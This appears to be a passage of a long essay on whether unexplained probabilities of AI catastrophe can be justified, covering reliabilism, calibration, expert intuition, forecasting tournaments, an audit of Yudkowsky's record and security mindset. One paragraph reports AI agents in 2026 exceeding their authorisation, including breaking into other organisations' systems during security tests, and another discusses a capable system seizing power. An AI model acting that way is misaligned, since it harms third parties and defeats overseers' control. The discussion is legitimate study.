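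Laukkonen and colleagues noted that feelings of insight usually accompany correct ideas, so they can be good evidence in some settings. People who solve an anagram can immediately check whether the letters fit. Someone who suddenly feels that the arguments about AI risk fit together has no such check, and the feeling may come from solving a smaller puzzle, such as finally understanding one difficult step in an argument.

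## Whether a forecaster can be justified without knowing the reasons

A feeling that the arguments about AI risk fit together might be a good guide to the truth even if the person who has it can't check that it is. Reliabilists think this could be enough to justify a belief, because they judge a belief by whether the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Internalists think instead that whatever justifies a belief must be something the believer can become aware of by reflecting. On their view, reliability that a person knows nothing about doesn't justify that person's belief.

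### Goldman's test

In *What is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) argues that a belief's justification depends on how reliable the process behind it is. He wanted to explain which beliefs people ordinarily count as justified. He noticed that people distrust beliefs that come from wishful thinking, confused reasoning, hasty generalisation and "mere hunch or guesswork", which often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. Justification also comes in degrees, so someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses one in the distance.

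A person can pass this test without being able to give any reasons. Goldman's example is someone who formed a belief on compelling evidence long ago and has since forgotten the evidence. They might be "at a loss" to justify the belief, but Goldman thinks it is still justified because it came from good evidence and a good memory. An AI researcher who remembers only the general impression left by hundreds of experiments could be in the same position. Internalists can reply that such people still have a reason they can reflect on, since they know that they remember the conclusion clearly and that their memory is usually good.

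A forecaster who is merely guessing fails Goldman's test, because Goldman lists hunches among the unreliable ways of forming beliefs. A forecaster's intuition passes only if it is the kind that usually turns out right.

### Norman and Truetemp

In 1980 BonJour challenged reliabilism with the imaginary case of Norman, whose clairvoyance is completely reliable on certain subjects. Norman has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance exists or whether he has it. One day his clairvoyance leads him to believe that the President is in New York, and he is right.

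BonJour thought Norman's belief about the President was unjustified. If Norman believes he is clairvoyant, he has no reason to, so that belief can't support the one about the President. If he doesn't believe it, it would be an accident from his own point of view if he were right about the President. BonJour then imagined that Norman also believes, on decent but inconclusive evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and that he must stake his life on one of the two beliefs. BonJour thought it more reasonable for Norman to bet on the Attorney General, even though his clairvoyance is in fact more reliable than his evidence.

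The philosopher Keith Lehrer gave a similar example in 1990. A surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr. Truetemp's head that measures the temperature and gives him accurate beliefs about it. Truetemp does not know why he has these beliefs, and he never consults a thermometer. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp does not know what the temperature is, and internalists usually add that his beliefs are not justified.

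An internalist who accepts Huemer's principle can disagree. Under that principle, if it seems to Norman that the President is in New York and Norman has no reason to doubt it, he has some justification for believing it.

Some philosophers reject the verdict on Norman altogether. Zalabardo, in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, argues that BonJour relies on a highly questionable idea of what it takes to believe responsibly. *Spectrum Epistemology* defends a compromise in which a belief like Norman's is rational but not justified.

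Goldman's own answer was to add a condition about reasons for doubt. He imagined Jones, whose parents falsely tell him that he had amnesia when he was seven and that his memories of that time are inventions. Jones has excellent reason to trust his parents, but he goes on believing his memories, which are genuine. Goldman agreed that these beliefs are unjustified, although a reliable process produced them. He therefore required that no other reliable process available to the person would have led them to give up the belief. Such processes include thinking through evidence the person already has, but not gathering more.

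In 1986 Goldman applied this condition to Norman. He argued that if Norman were clairvoyant, he would probably have noticed signs of it, such as unexplained beliefs that turned out to be right when checked. Since he has noticed none, he should conclude that he has no such power. Truetemp could reason similarly, because he knows that people can't normally tell the exact temperature without a thermometer.

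If a forecaster's unexplained sense of doom about AI is reliable, it should have warned them about smaller problems that later occurred. If they can't think of any such warnings, they have some reason to doubt it. Many forecasters already have other reasons to doubt that their sense is reliable, and under Goldman's condition these undercutting defeaters also count against their being justified.

### What chicken sexers know

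People often cite chicken sexers, the hatchery workers who sort day-old chicks by sex, as a real case of justification without reasons. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey 2002) reports the usual description, in which experts look at a chick's rear end and see that it is male or female, but often claim to have no idea how they decide.

Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, found that much of the skill of chick sexing was easy to describe. They observed and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important area on a set of pictures. That area contains the bead, a swelling about the size of a pinhead. They noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females, and Carlson agreed that this was the difference. They then wrote instructions on where to look and what shape to look for.

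Students and university staff who knew nothing about chicks judged the sex of chicks in 18 pictures and got 60.5% right, where guessing would give 50%. After about a minute with the instruction sheet, they got 84% right. Other novices, who saw the pictures twice without the sheet, went from 59% to 54%. Five professional chick sexers, who had worked full time for an average of 24 years, scored 72% on the same pictures.

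This does not mean that the novices could have replaced the professionals. The pictures showed mainly rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live chick can press on the bead to see its shape better. The professionals reported about 99% accuracy at work, and Biederman and Shiffrar thought it highly unlikely that their novices could match this. But after reading the sheet, the novices tended to get the same pictures wrong as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on each picture rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the sheet described much of what the professionals relied on.

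The sexers also had some reasons. They said they looked at the bead, and some described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But they lacked a simple general rule, and none recalled seeing diagrams like those on the sheet during training. Much of their knowledge was therefore relational in Collins's sense, meaning that people could have put it into words but hadn't. A forecaster who can't explain a sense of danger might likewise learn something from an interviewer who shows them many AI systems or safety plans and asks them to point to what looks wrong.

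But the sheet did not replace all of the experience. Sexers estimated that they reached 95% accuracy in a few months but needed two to six years to reach their best, and they spent much of that time learning very rare types.

Chicken sexers also differ from Norman because they know how accurate they are. Experts checked trainees' birds, and sexers sometimes cut open a doubtful chick to confirm its sex. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer had to be right more than 97% of the time to earn anything. Even an internalist can accept that the sexers' beliefs are justified, because their record is a reason they can reflect on. The example therefore shows only that people who know they do something well can be justified without knowing how they do it.

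### From beliefs to probabilities

Goldman's test applies to beliefs, which are true or false. A credence of 60% is neither, so reliabilists need another way to judge the process that produced it. Tang (2016) shows in *Reliability Theories of Justified Credence* that counting how often the favored outcome happens is not enough. In a city where it rains on 90% of days, someone who always gives rain a 51% chance favors the outcome that usually happens, but 51% is much too low.

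Dunn (2015), in *Reliability for Degrees of Belief*, follows a suggestion by the philosopher Frank Ramsey and counts a process as reliable if it is well calibrated. In his example, two doctors see the same 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 of whom have a fracture. One doctor considers only the swelling. The other also asks about pain. Of the 50 patients with little pain, 25 have a fracture, and of the 50 with severe pain, 45 do. The third doctor in the table, who always expects the worst, is an invented addition to Dunn's example. The calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual share of patients with a fracture, so 0 means perfect calibration.

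| What the doctor considers | Stated probability of a fracture | Actual share | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swelling only | 70% for everyone | 70% | 0 | 0.21 |
| Swelling and pain | 50% with little pain, 90% with severe pain | 50% and 90% | 0 | 0.17 |
| Swelling only, expecting the worst | 90% for everyone | 70% | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The first two doctors are both perfectly calibrated, but the second is more informative and so has a better Brier score. Dunn still prefers calibration as a measure of reliability, because forecasters get worse Brier scores when they face uncertain questions. He imagines a birdwatcher who sees a blue patch in a tree, which is a blue jay 95% of the time, and a red patch, which is a cardinal 70% of the time because it is sometimes berries. A credence of 70% in the cardinal is right and gets an average Brier score of 0.21. A credence of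 60% in the blue jay is too low but gets a better score, 0.17. If Dunn is right, a forecaster who says 60% can be as reliable as one who says 99%.

A good record can also come from luck. Dunn describes a professor who lies to the first student who asks a question each day, tells the truth to the second, and keeps alternating. A student who always happens to ask second or fourth will form only true beliefs, but her method is not reliable. Dunn therefore counts what a process would have produced in similar circumstances as well as what it actually produced. An AI researcher known for three bold predictions that came true might have been lucky in the same way.

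Tang looks at the grounds of a credence, which are the experiences and other mental states a person bases it on. In his account, a 60% credence is justified if claims that people accept on such grounds are true about 60% of the time and the person has no further grounds that would change the figure. For example, a doctor who has noticed only swelling is justified in giving a fracture 70%, but not if she has also noticed severe pain. Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, argues that a person's own perspective can also defeat the justification of a credence, which brings Tang's account closer to internalism.

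The philosopher Richard Pettigrew, in *What is justified credence?* (2018, final version 2021), starts with two people who are 90% confident that tomorrow will be sunny. Aafira remembers that about nine in ten days like today were followed by sun. Halim just likes the sun. Only Aafira's credence seems justified. Pettigrew shows that the same credences are justified under Dunn's and Tang's approaches if both identify a process by the grounds it uses, although Dunn himself defines only reliability and does not claim that it is sufficient for justification.

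Pettigrew objects that neither account explains why anyone should care about being justified, and his own account starts from the value of accuracy. According to *On Justified Credence*, he holds that a credence is justified when it equals the ideal one given the person's evidence. If 70% of patients with swollen fingers have a fracture, a doctor who knows only about the swelling gets the best expected Brier score by saying 70%. The three accounts therefore agree on this case. Pettigrew avoids the birdwatcher problem because he uses accuracy to compare credences based on the same evidence, not to compare easy questions with hard ones.

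### Which forecasts count as the same kind

All of these accounts need more than one case, since a single event either happens or doesn't. Tang discusses a student, Ida, who is 90% confident that Darwin was born in 1809 because her biology teacher said so. Since this belief is about a single event, Tang looks at other things Ida believes on the same basis, such as what her teacher tells her about the rest of Darwin's life. If about 90% of those are true, her credence may well be justified.

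The same idea could work for AI catastrophe, but someone has to decide which other forecasts come from the same process. This difficulty is known as the generality problem. Goldman noticed it in 1979, and the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman made it a central objection to reliabilism in 1998. Suppose an experienced forecaster gives AI catastrophe a 60% chance. The table describes the process behind that forecast in four ways, using invented numbers.

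| Description of the process | Forecasts of about 60% | How many came true |
|---|---|---|
| This person's one-year geopolitical forecasts | 200 | 118 (59%) |
| This person's forecasts about AI more than three years ahead | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Anyone's predictions of an unprecedented technological disaster | 50 | 2 (4%) |
| This person's forecast of AI catastrophe | 1 | Not yet known |

The 60% looks justified if we judge the forecaster by the geopolitical forecasts, which are very well calibrated, but it is about fifteen times too high if we use predictions of technological disaster. The last description is useless because it covers only one case, and a process with only one case is either always right or always wrong.

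Optimists face the same problem. An AI company executive who puts the risk at 1% might belong with engineers who correctly dismissed public fears about a new technology, or with executives who said their products were safe when they weren't.

Goldman suggested that the relevant processes should be "content-neutral", meaning they should work on claims about any subject. This would count against all four descriptions, because each one mentions a subject, and would favor something like "this person's intuitive forecasts". But a person's intuitions can be good on one subject and poor on another, and Goldman's rule ignores that difference.

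The philosopher William Alston proposed looking at the psychological mechanism that produced the belief. If Ida's mind responds to her biology teacher's statements about Darwin in general, those statements are the right comparison, and the pitch of the teacher's voice is irrelevant. Tang relies on this answer but points out that it assumes there is always one definite mechanism, an assumption Alston did not fully defend.

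Alston's proposal gives a reasonable test for AI forecasts. The forecaster's geopolitical record is relevant if they reached 60% in the same way they forecast elections, for instance by starting from how often similar things happen and adjusting for the details, but not if the figure came from a feeling of dread when they imagined superintelligent machines. But a forecaster with tacit grounds would struggle to say which of these happened, because they can't describe how they reached the figure, and Nisbett and Wilson's research suggests that their best guess could be wrong.

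Pettigrew adopts a solution from the philosopher Juan Comesaña, who identifies the process by the grounds on which the person bases the belief. The forecaster's reliability then depends on how often catastrophe would happen in situations where the forecaster had exactly this sense of danger. This defines reliability clearly, but no one can count those situations, so the definition doesn't help anyone find out whether the forecaster is reliable.

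Comesaña has argued that every complete theory of justification faces some version of the generality problem, because every theory must distinguish people who base a belief on good evidence from people who have the same evidence but believe out of wishful thinking. The problem is therefore not a reason to prefer internalism.

### With and without a known record

Suppose the forecaster in the invented example has kept track of their geopolitical forecasts and knows that 118 out of 200 came true. Reliabilists and internalists can agree that a credence of about 60% in their next election forecast is justified. The forecaster doesn't need to know how their intuition works, because their record is a reason to trust it, just as a chicken sexer's record is.

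Reliabilists can say that the 60% forecast of AI catastrophe is justified if it comes from the same reliable process, even if the forecaster can't show that it does. Internalists would also ask for a reason to think it does. The forecaster could supply one by testing their intuition on questions closer to the subject, such as how fast AI systems will improve over three years or which safety methods will fail. If they have already done this and only 40% of their 60% forecasts came true, both theories count against staying at 60%, because the forecaster, like Jones, now has a reason for doubt.

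A forecaster who has never kept a record of their forecasts is in a weaker position. Most internalists would deny that an unexplained 60% forecast is justified, though they could accept a vaguer claim, such as that the risk is serious, if the forecaster has reasons for it. Huemer would allow the forecaster some justification, though probably not for anything as precise as 60%. Under Goldman's theory, the forecaster could even be fully justified without knowing it, provided the process behind the forecast is reliable and nothing they already know should make them doubt it.

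But the forecaster can't use Goldman's theory to defend the 60% to anyone else. The theory implies that the number is justified if the intuition is reliable, and a listener who asks for a defense usually wants to know whether the intuition is reliable.

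## Whether the forecaster's experience could have trained a reliable intuition

A listener who can't test an intuition directly can ask how the forecaster could have acquired it. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) explains which kinds of experience produce trustworthy intuitions. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein had studied experts who rely on it successfully. They expected to disagree about many things but mostly agreed.

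### Valid cues and practice

Kahneman and Klein treat skilled intuition as recognition. Something in a situation reminds an expert of patterns stored in memory, and the memory supplies the answer. This works only under two conditions:

- The environment has to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes.
- The person needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

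Experts can have reliable intuitions without knowing which cues they respond to. Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then wrote a course to teach the signs to new nurses.

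Klein found similar skill in firefighting commanders. They usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they saw a problem. They could do this because they had more than ten years of experience and because burning buildings very probably give some sign before they collapse.

Long-range political forecasting is at the other extreme. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts over about twenty years. Their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that nobody can learn to make such forecasts, because history is too complex. They point out that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the 20th century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody can say how.

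Kahneman and Klein count poker as an environment with valid cues, because good players reliably find favorable bets even though they lose many hands. A forecaster can likewise be skilled without being certain about AI, but they need practice comparable to the thousands of hands from which a poker player learns.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

People can't tell by introspection whether an intuition comes from skill or from a mental shortcut. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After the tests and an interview, he felt sure he knew how well each candidate would do. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but he went on feeling just as sure about each new candidate.

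According to Kahneman and Klein, people tend to feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is thin and repetitive. Someone who has read fifty essays predicting AI catastrophe may be impressed by how well they agree, when they may agree only because the writers borrowed from one another. The same can happen to someone who reads only optimists.

People's confidence is more informative when they know where their competence ends. Kahneman and Klein observe that weather forecasters and engineers, who get clear feedback, usually resist requests to judge matters outside their field. A forecaster who can say which parts of the AI question they cannot judge is therefore somewhat more credible than one who is equally sure about all of it.

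Some people also learn far more than others from the same experience. Kahneman and Klein note that the greatest chess players recognise patterns that other grandmasters miss, although the weaker players can see that the greatest are right once someone leads them through the position. Yudkowsky might have an exceptional talent like this. But Ngo and Shah spent many hours going through his reasoning with him and still disagreed with much of it. That is some evidence against this, though not very strong, because they couldn't settle the argument by playing out the moves, as chess players can.

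### Kind and wicked learning environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind learning environments, in which feedback teaches people the right lessons, from wicked ones, in which it misleads them. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early 20th-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them. His predictions then came true, which gave him false confidence in his intuition.

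In 2015 Hogarth and his colleagues called a learning environment kind if the situation in which people learn closely matches the one in which they use what they learned. Firefighters who have learned from ordinary buildings may misjudge a skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its heat shielding. AI researchers have a similar problem, because they learn from systems that people can still correct or switch off, but a catastrophe would probably involve a system that people can't.

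Feedback about AI can mislead both optimists and pessimists. Optimists may take each year without a catastrophe as confirmation, although pessimists don't expect a catastrophe until AI is much more capable. Pessimists may see any test result as confirming their fears. A good warning can also look like a false alarm if developers respond by fixing the problem, because the predicted disaster then never happens.

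### Which parts of the question give feedback

Nobody can learn to forecast AI catastrophes by observing them, but an overall probability depends on several smaller judgments, some of which forecasters can practise.

Forecasters get their best feedback on the speed of AI progress. Companies release new models every few months, and others soon measure what the models can do. A forecaster who writes predictions down can find out within a year whether they expect too much or too little progress.

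Forecasters can also learn from how AI systems fail. When Yudkowsky and Ngo argued in 2021 about how capable agents would behave, they had almost no examples of AI agents acting in the world. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had exceeded their authorisation, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. Anyone who had predicted that capable agents would use harmful means that nobody had asked for deserves credit. People who study many such incidents may develop a good sense of which restrictions and training methods tend to fail.

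However, the incidents do not test the most important part of a pessimist's forecast, that a far more capable system would try to take power permanently and succeed. Optimists can point out that the developers noticed and responded, and that people remained in control, but pessimists can reply that the same failure in a much stronger system might be impossible to undo. Neither side expected the agents of 2026 to destroy humanity, so the fact that they didn't is not evidence for either view.

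Forecasters get slower feedback on how companies and governments respond to danger. They learned something when both companies paused some of their training after the incidents, but each crisis differs from the last and governments may take years to act. Someone could become good at predicting whether a particular law will pass this year without being able to predict how governments will treat superintelligence in 2035. The second forecast is close to the kind that Tetlock's experts made badly.

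Even excellent judgment on these questions leaves a wide range for the final probability. Suppose a forecaster correctly estimates a 40% chance that people will build a far more capable system without adequate precautions. If the chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe could be anything from 5% to 90%, the probability of catastrophe by this route ranges from 2% to 36%.

Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be skilled at only some of their tasks, which they call "fractionated expertise". Auditors may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. A financial analyst may be good at telling whether a company will succeed but unable to tell whether its shares are too cheap, because the price already reflects what the public knows. Both professionals and observers find it hard to see where the skill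 ends. A researcher who can sense that a training run is about to fail may therefore feel equally sure about a forecast of AI catastrophe, and their colleagues may trust both judgments.

### What forecasting tournaments have found

Tetlock's later work showed that some people can forecast world events well over shorter periods. From 2011 to 2015, an American intelligence research agency held a forecasting tournament with nearly 500 questions, most of which resolved within a year. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. The project called its top 2% of forecasters superforecasters. According to *Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, about 70% of them stayed in the top group from one year to the next, too many for luck alone to explain.

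The same book reports that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's earlier study fell toward chance for forecasts around five years ahead. Most estimates of AI catastrophe cover longer periods, so even a superforecaster's record is only indirect evidence of how accurate those estimates are.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters and experts to forecast long-term dangers, including AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages over four months. The institute rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they had a reason to share what they knew.

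According to a machine-written summary on Longterm Wiki, the median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, and structured debate barely narrowed this roughly eightfold gap. Both groups had a claim to expertise, since the experts knew more about the subject and the superforecasters had shown that they could forecast other things.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters were about as accurate overall as experts answering questions in their own field. But as the institute explains in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives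 the average probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
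| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These four outcomes are closely related, since a forecaster who expected rapid progress in AI would have done better on all of them. It is therefore safer to count them as little more than one result. On average, the experts gave the outcomes about 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Treating the outcomes as independent and multiplying the probabilities would instead make the evidence favor the experts by about 65 to 1.

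On the climate questions, both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected fast change in their own fields generally, which happened to be right in that case.

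Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. This is partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. The result also fits a pattern that Kahneman and Klein describe. In a review of 136 studies that compared professionals' judgments with statistical rules, mostly in psychology and medicine, the rules did clearly better in 63 and the professionals in only 8. One reason is that people use weak cues inconsistently. No one can build such a rule for AI catastrophe without past cases, but anyone who claims a special feel for AI progress should at least be able to predict it better than a trend line does.

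Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, which is the most important result for assessing unexplained probabilities of catastrophe. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest. A listener therefore can't choose between a 60% and a 1% estimate just by asking who scored better on questions about the next three years.

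This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 38 questions had resolved, few of them concerned AI, and the participants were all fairly accurate, which makes it hard to detect a link between accuracy and anything else. The next large group of questions will resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

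### How to audit one person's record

Most people who offer a p(doom) have never entered a forecasting tournament, so a listener has to piece together their record from their writing. Garfinkel (2022) did this for Yudkowsky in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argues that Yudkowsky tends to express dramatic views with too much confidence, and that people should not defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. The table lists Garfinkel's main examples.

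| Yudkowsky's view | When | How it has turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology would probably arrive by 2010 and cause human extinction by default | 1999 | It did not arrive |
| His team would build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | It did not |
| A small team with little computing power could build an AI that suddenly became overwhelmingly powerful | 2008 | AI progress has needed enormous computing power, but a sudden jump is still possible |
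| The arguments for AI risk justified a probability of doom of around 50% | Early 2010s | Researchers disagree |
| Arguments from expected utility theory give strong support to fears about AI | 2016 | Researchers disagree |

Garfinkel also complains that Yudkowsky has not publicly taken these mistakes into account when judging his own forecasts.

Yudkowsky's track record depends on which predictions count and how confident he was in them. Only the forecasts from 1999 and 2001 have clearly failed. The 2001 document called its dates "only a guess", so missing them should count against him less than missing a firm prediction would.

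The 2008 view is harder to score. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a post comparing the two men's predictions, thought it reasonable to postpone judgment on most of the questions they debated. Hanson's record has failures too. Garfinkel notes that Hanson praised Cyc, a long-running project to hand-code common-sense knowledge for computers, which now looks like a dead end.

The last two rows should carry little weight in an audit, because they depend on whether Yudkowsky's arguments are good. Someone who thinks the arguments are weak will count them as mistakes and trust Yudkowsky less without learning anything new about his reliability.

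Garfinkel says that he picked unfavorable examples and that a fuller review would surely look better for Yudkowsky. He thinks his selection is fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes and many readers already have a very high opinion of him. That is a reason to publish the list, but it can't show how often Yudkowsky fails, since someone who got 80 out of 100 bold predictions right would still have made enough mistakes to fill a list of six.

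A fairer audit would fix the rule for including predictions before seeing them. An auditor might take every dated prediction about technology in a chosen set of writings, note how confident the forecaster was in each, and compare it with what others were predicting at the time. The audit would have to include Yudkowsky's successes, such as giving the Olympiad gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did.

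Even this method would favor people who say little. Ngo, who had argued with Yudkowsky at length, replied to Garfinkel that others have cleaner records mostly because they never made big claims. In Ngo's view, a mixed record comes with working on new problems, and Yudkowsky has been one of the best thinkers in the world on a very difficult one. He also suggested that Yudkowsky may be reporting what his own model implies, while other people report a probability they have adjusted toward their colleagues' views. A forecaster who never adjusts would then seem overconfident next to an equally good one who does.

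Garfinkel answered that having original ideas and giving accurate probabilities are separate abilities. Ngo agreed there was a good case that Yudkowsky is overconfident, and they disagreed mainly about how much this matters. Ngo thought people should look to Yudkowsky for which ideas to take seriously, not for exact probabilities. Shah replied that exact probabilities matter a great deal to anyone deciding how to spend money now. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, work to prevent extinction by a pandemic can matter in only one future out of 10,000, compared with half of futures if the chance is 50%.

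An auditor also has to judge whether skill or error in one area carries over to another. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky's nanotechnology forecast is relevant because, like his present forecast about AI, it expressed unusually high confidence that a new technology would soon kill everyone. Yudkowsky had also thought hard about it and helped to found an institute partly because of it. But he was about 20 at the time and has since disowned everything he wrote before 2003. It is reasonable to count the forecast against him, but not heavily.

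His successes also carry over imperfectly to predicting catastrophe. He saw early that AI would become powerful, and that should make people take his warnings more seriously than a stranger's. It does not show that he can tell whether a far more capable system will end in catastrophe 60% or 99% of the time, because none of the predictions anyone can score so far concerned such a system.

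## Security mindset as a claimed skill in judging alignment proposals

Some alignment researchers say they can look at a plan for making AI safe and see that it will fail, sometimes before they can explain how. They call this skill security mindset, after a habit of thought among people who protect computer systems, and it is closer to criticism than to forecasting. It produces judgments about particular plans rather than a general sense of doom, and other people can check some of those judgments.

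### Thinking about how things fail

In *The Security Mindset* (2008), the security expert Bruce Schneier argued that engineers think about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how someone could make them fail. He gave the example of a toy ant farm that he and a friend had opened, which came with a card to send off for the ants. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would post live ants to anyone a customer named.

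He took another example from a student on a security course at the University of Washington, who collected her car after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. Most customers would be pleased that it was so easy, but someone with a security mindset would wonder whether anyone who knew a customer's name could take the car.

Several readers objected in the comments that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another commenter, Pat Cahalan, defended Schneier's distinction by answering that engineers mostly plan for failures nobody intends, such as a flood or a lightning strike, while security professionals plan for an intelligent opponent. He added that accidents are often far more likely than attacks.

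Yudkowsky took up the idea in a pair of fictional dialogues in which Coral, a security professional, tries to explain her work to Amber, a philanthropist. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), Coral imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, a random input has a 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ chance of doing so, and ordinary use would never reveal the problem. An opponent who understands the program can search for a bad input and may find one quickly.

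Yudkowsky divides the skill into two parts. The first, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking each one. People with the full security mindset also look for assumptions in their own reasoning that might be false, and try to find a design that doesn't need them.

His example is a computer that has to check passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the password file, so they hide it. Then they encrypt it and hide the key somewhere else. They could go on to hide seven keys in seven places, but anyone who could read the whole disk would get all seven. Someone with a security mindset notices that every version assumes thieves can't read what the computer has stored, and so has the computer keep only a hash of each password. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to reverse. A thief who reads the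 file still has nothing the computer will accept as a password.

Yudkowsky wants people to judge plans for AI in the same way. He once discussed measuring how fast an AI system was improving itself, in case it had a breakthrough overnight while nobody was watching. The other person doubted that progress would be so fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess the speed. He suggested that the system could stop after a fixed amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, which would be safe at any speed as long as the stopping mechanism worked.

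### Whether it is a real skill, and whether it is tacit

Coral says that security mindset is "not entirely effable" and that many people may be unable to think this way, but that practice helps a great deal. In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, she argues that people who have the skill notice when others lack it, but that ordinary paranoids struggle to tell a real expert from someone who merely sounds careful.

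If Coral is right, someone who can't see why a plan is doomed also can't tell whether the critic has a rare skill or is just pessimistic. Amber asks Coral how she knows she isn't one of the people who overrate themselves. Coral warns that some talented people underrate themselves, but she never offers a way to tell which group someone is in. Yudkowsky faced the same difficulty in 2021, when he could not convey his understanding of intelligence to Ngo.

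However, Coral does suggest an exercise that makes part of the skill explicit. She asks Amber to write down why she believes a system is safe, then to replace every hopeful phrase with a plain fact. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes two claims:

- Every password has at least 50 bits of entropy, which means that guessing it is as hard as picking one item out of 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion.
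- No attacker can make more than a trillion guesses in total.

If both claims are true, an attacker has roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of guessing a given password, and Amber can now check each claim. Coral breaks the limit on guesses down into three smaller claims: each connection allows one guess per second, the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections at once, and the attack lasts less than a month. Together these allow just under 800 billion guesses. A critic of an alignment plan could list claims in the same way, and a listener who lacks the critic's talent could still ask which of them are doubtful. Coral says she is "wildly guessing" that the exercise would teach the deeper skill.

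Few studies have examined the security mindset directly. In *The security mindset*, Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having it. They concluded that it has three connected parts, which are monitoring for anything odd, investigating oddities to find flaws, and evaluating how much a flaw matters in a larger context. These parts develop in different ways. The professionals mostly spoke well of the mindset but also reported strain on their mental health, tension at work and damage to their personal relationships.

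The interviews are good evidence that professionals recognise a common way of thinking. They are much weaker evidence that this way of thinking makes anyone more accurate, because the researchers chose people who already believed they had the skill and did not test how well those people found flaws. A habit of staying suspicious outside work might also be a sign that people suspect flaws where there are none.

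Evaluation matters most for estimating a probability. At the car dealership, it would mean asking whether thieves often try this and whether insurance would cover a stolen car. Schneier treated such questions as ordinary expertise and thought the important thing was noticing the weakness. If he is right, someone can have an excellent security mindset and still be poor at judging how much harm a weakness will do.

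It is also unclear how far people can learn the skill. Schneier suspected that it is much harder to teach than a subject like cryptography, but he praised the Washington course for trying. Yudkowsky mentions a professor who tested students on the first 100 digits of pi so that they would have to find a way to cheat. Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, complain that much research on security education draws little on what is known about how people learn.

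An anonymous comment on the second dialogue gives some reason to think that outsiders can recognise the skill. It describes a medical equipment company that put one of its own managers in charge of security. He hired consultants, went to training courses and hacker conferences, and after some years could judge the consultants' work and hire good people. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a patient listener can learn to tell who is competent without starting as an expert.

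### Proving a flaw by breaking something

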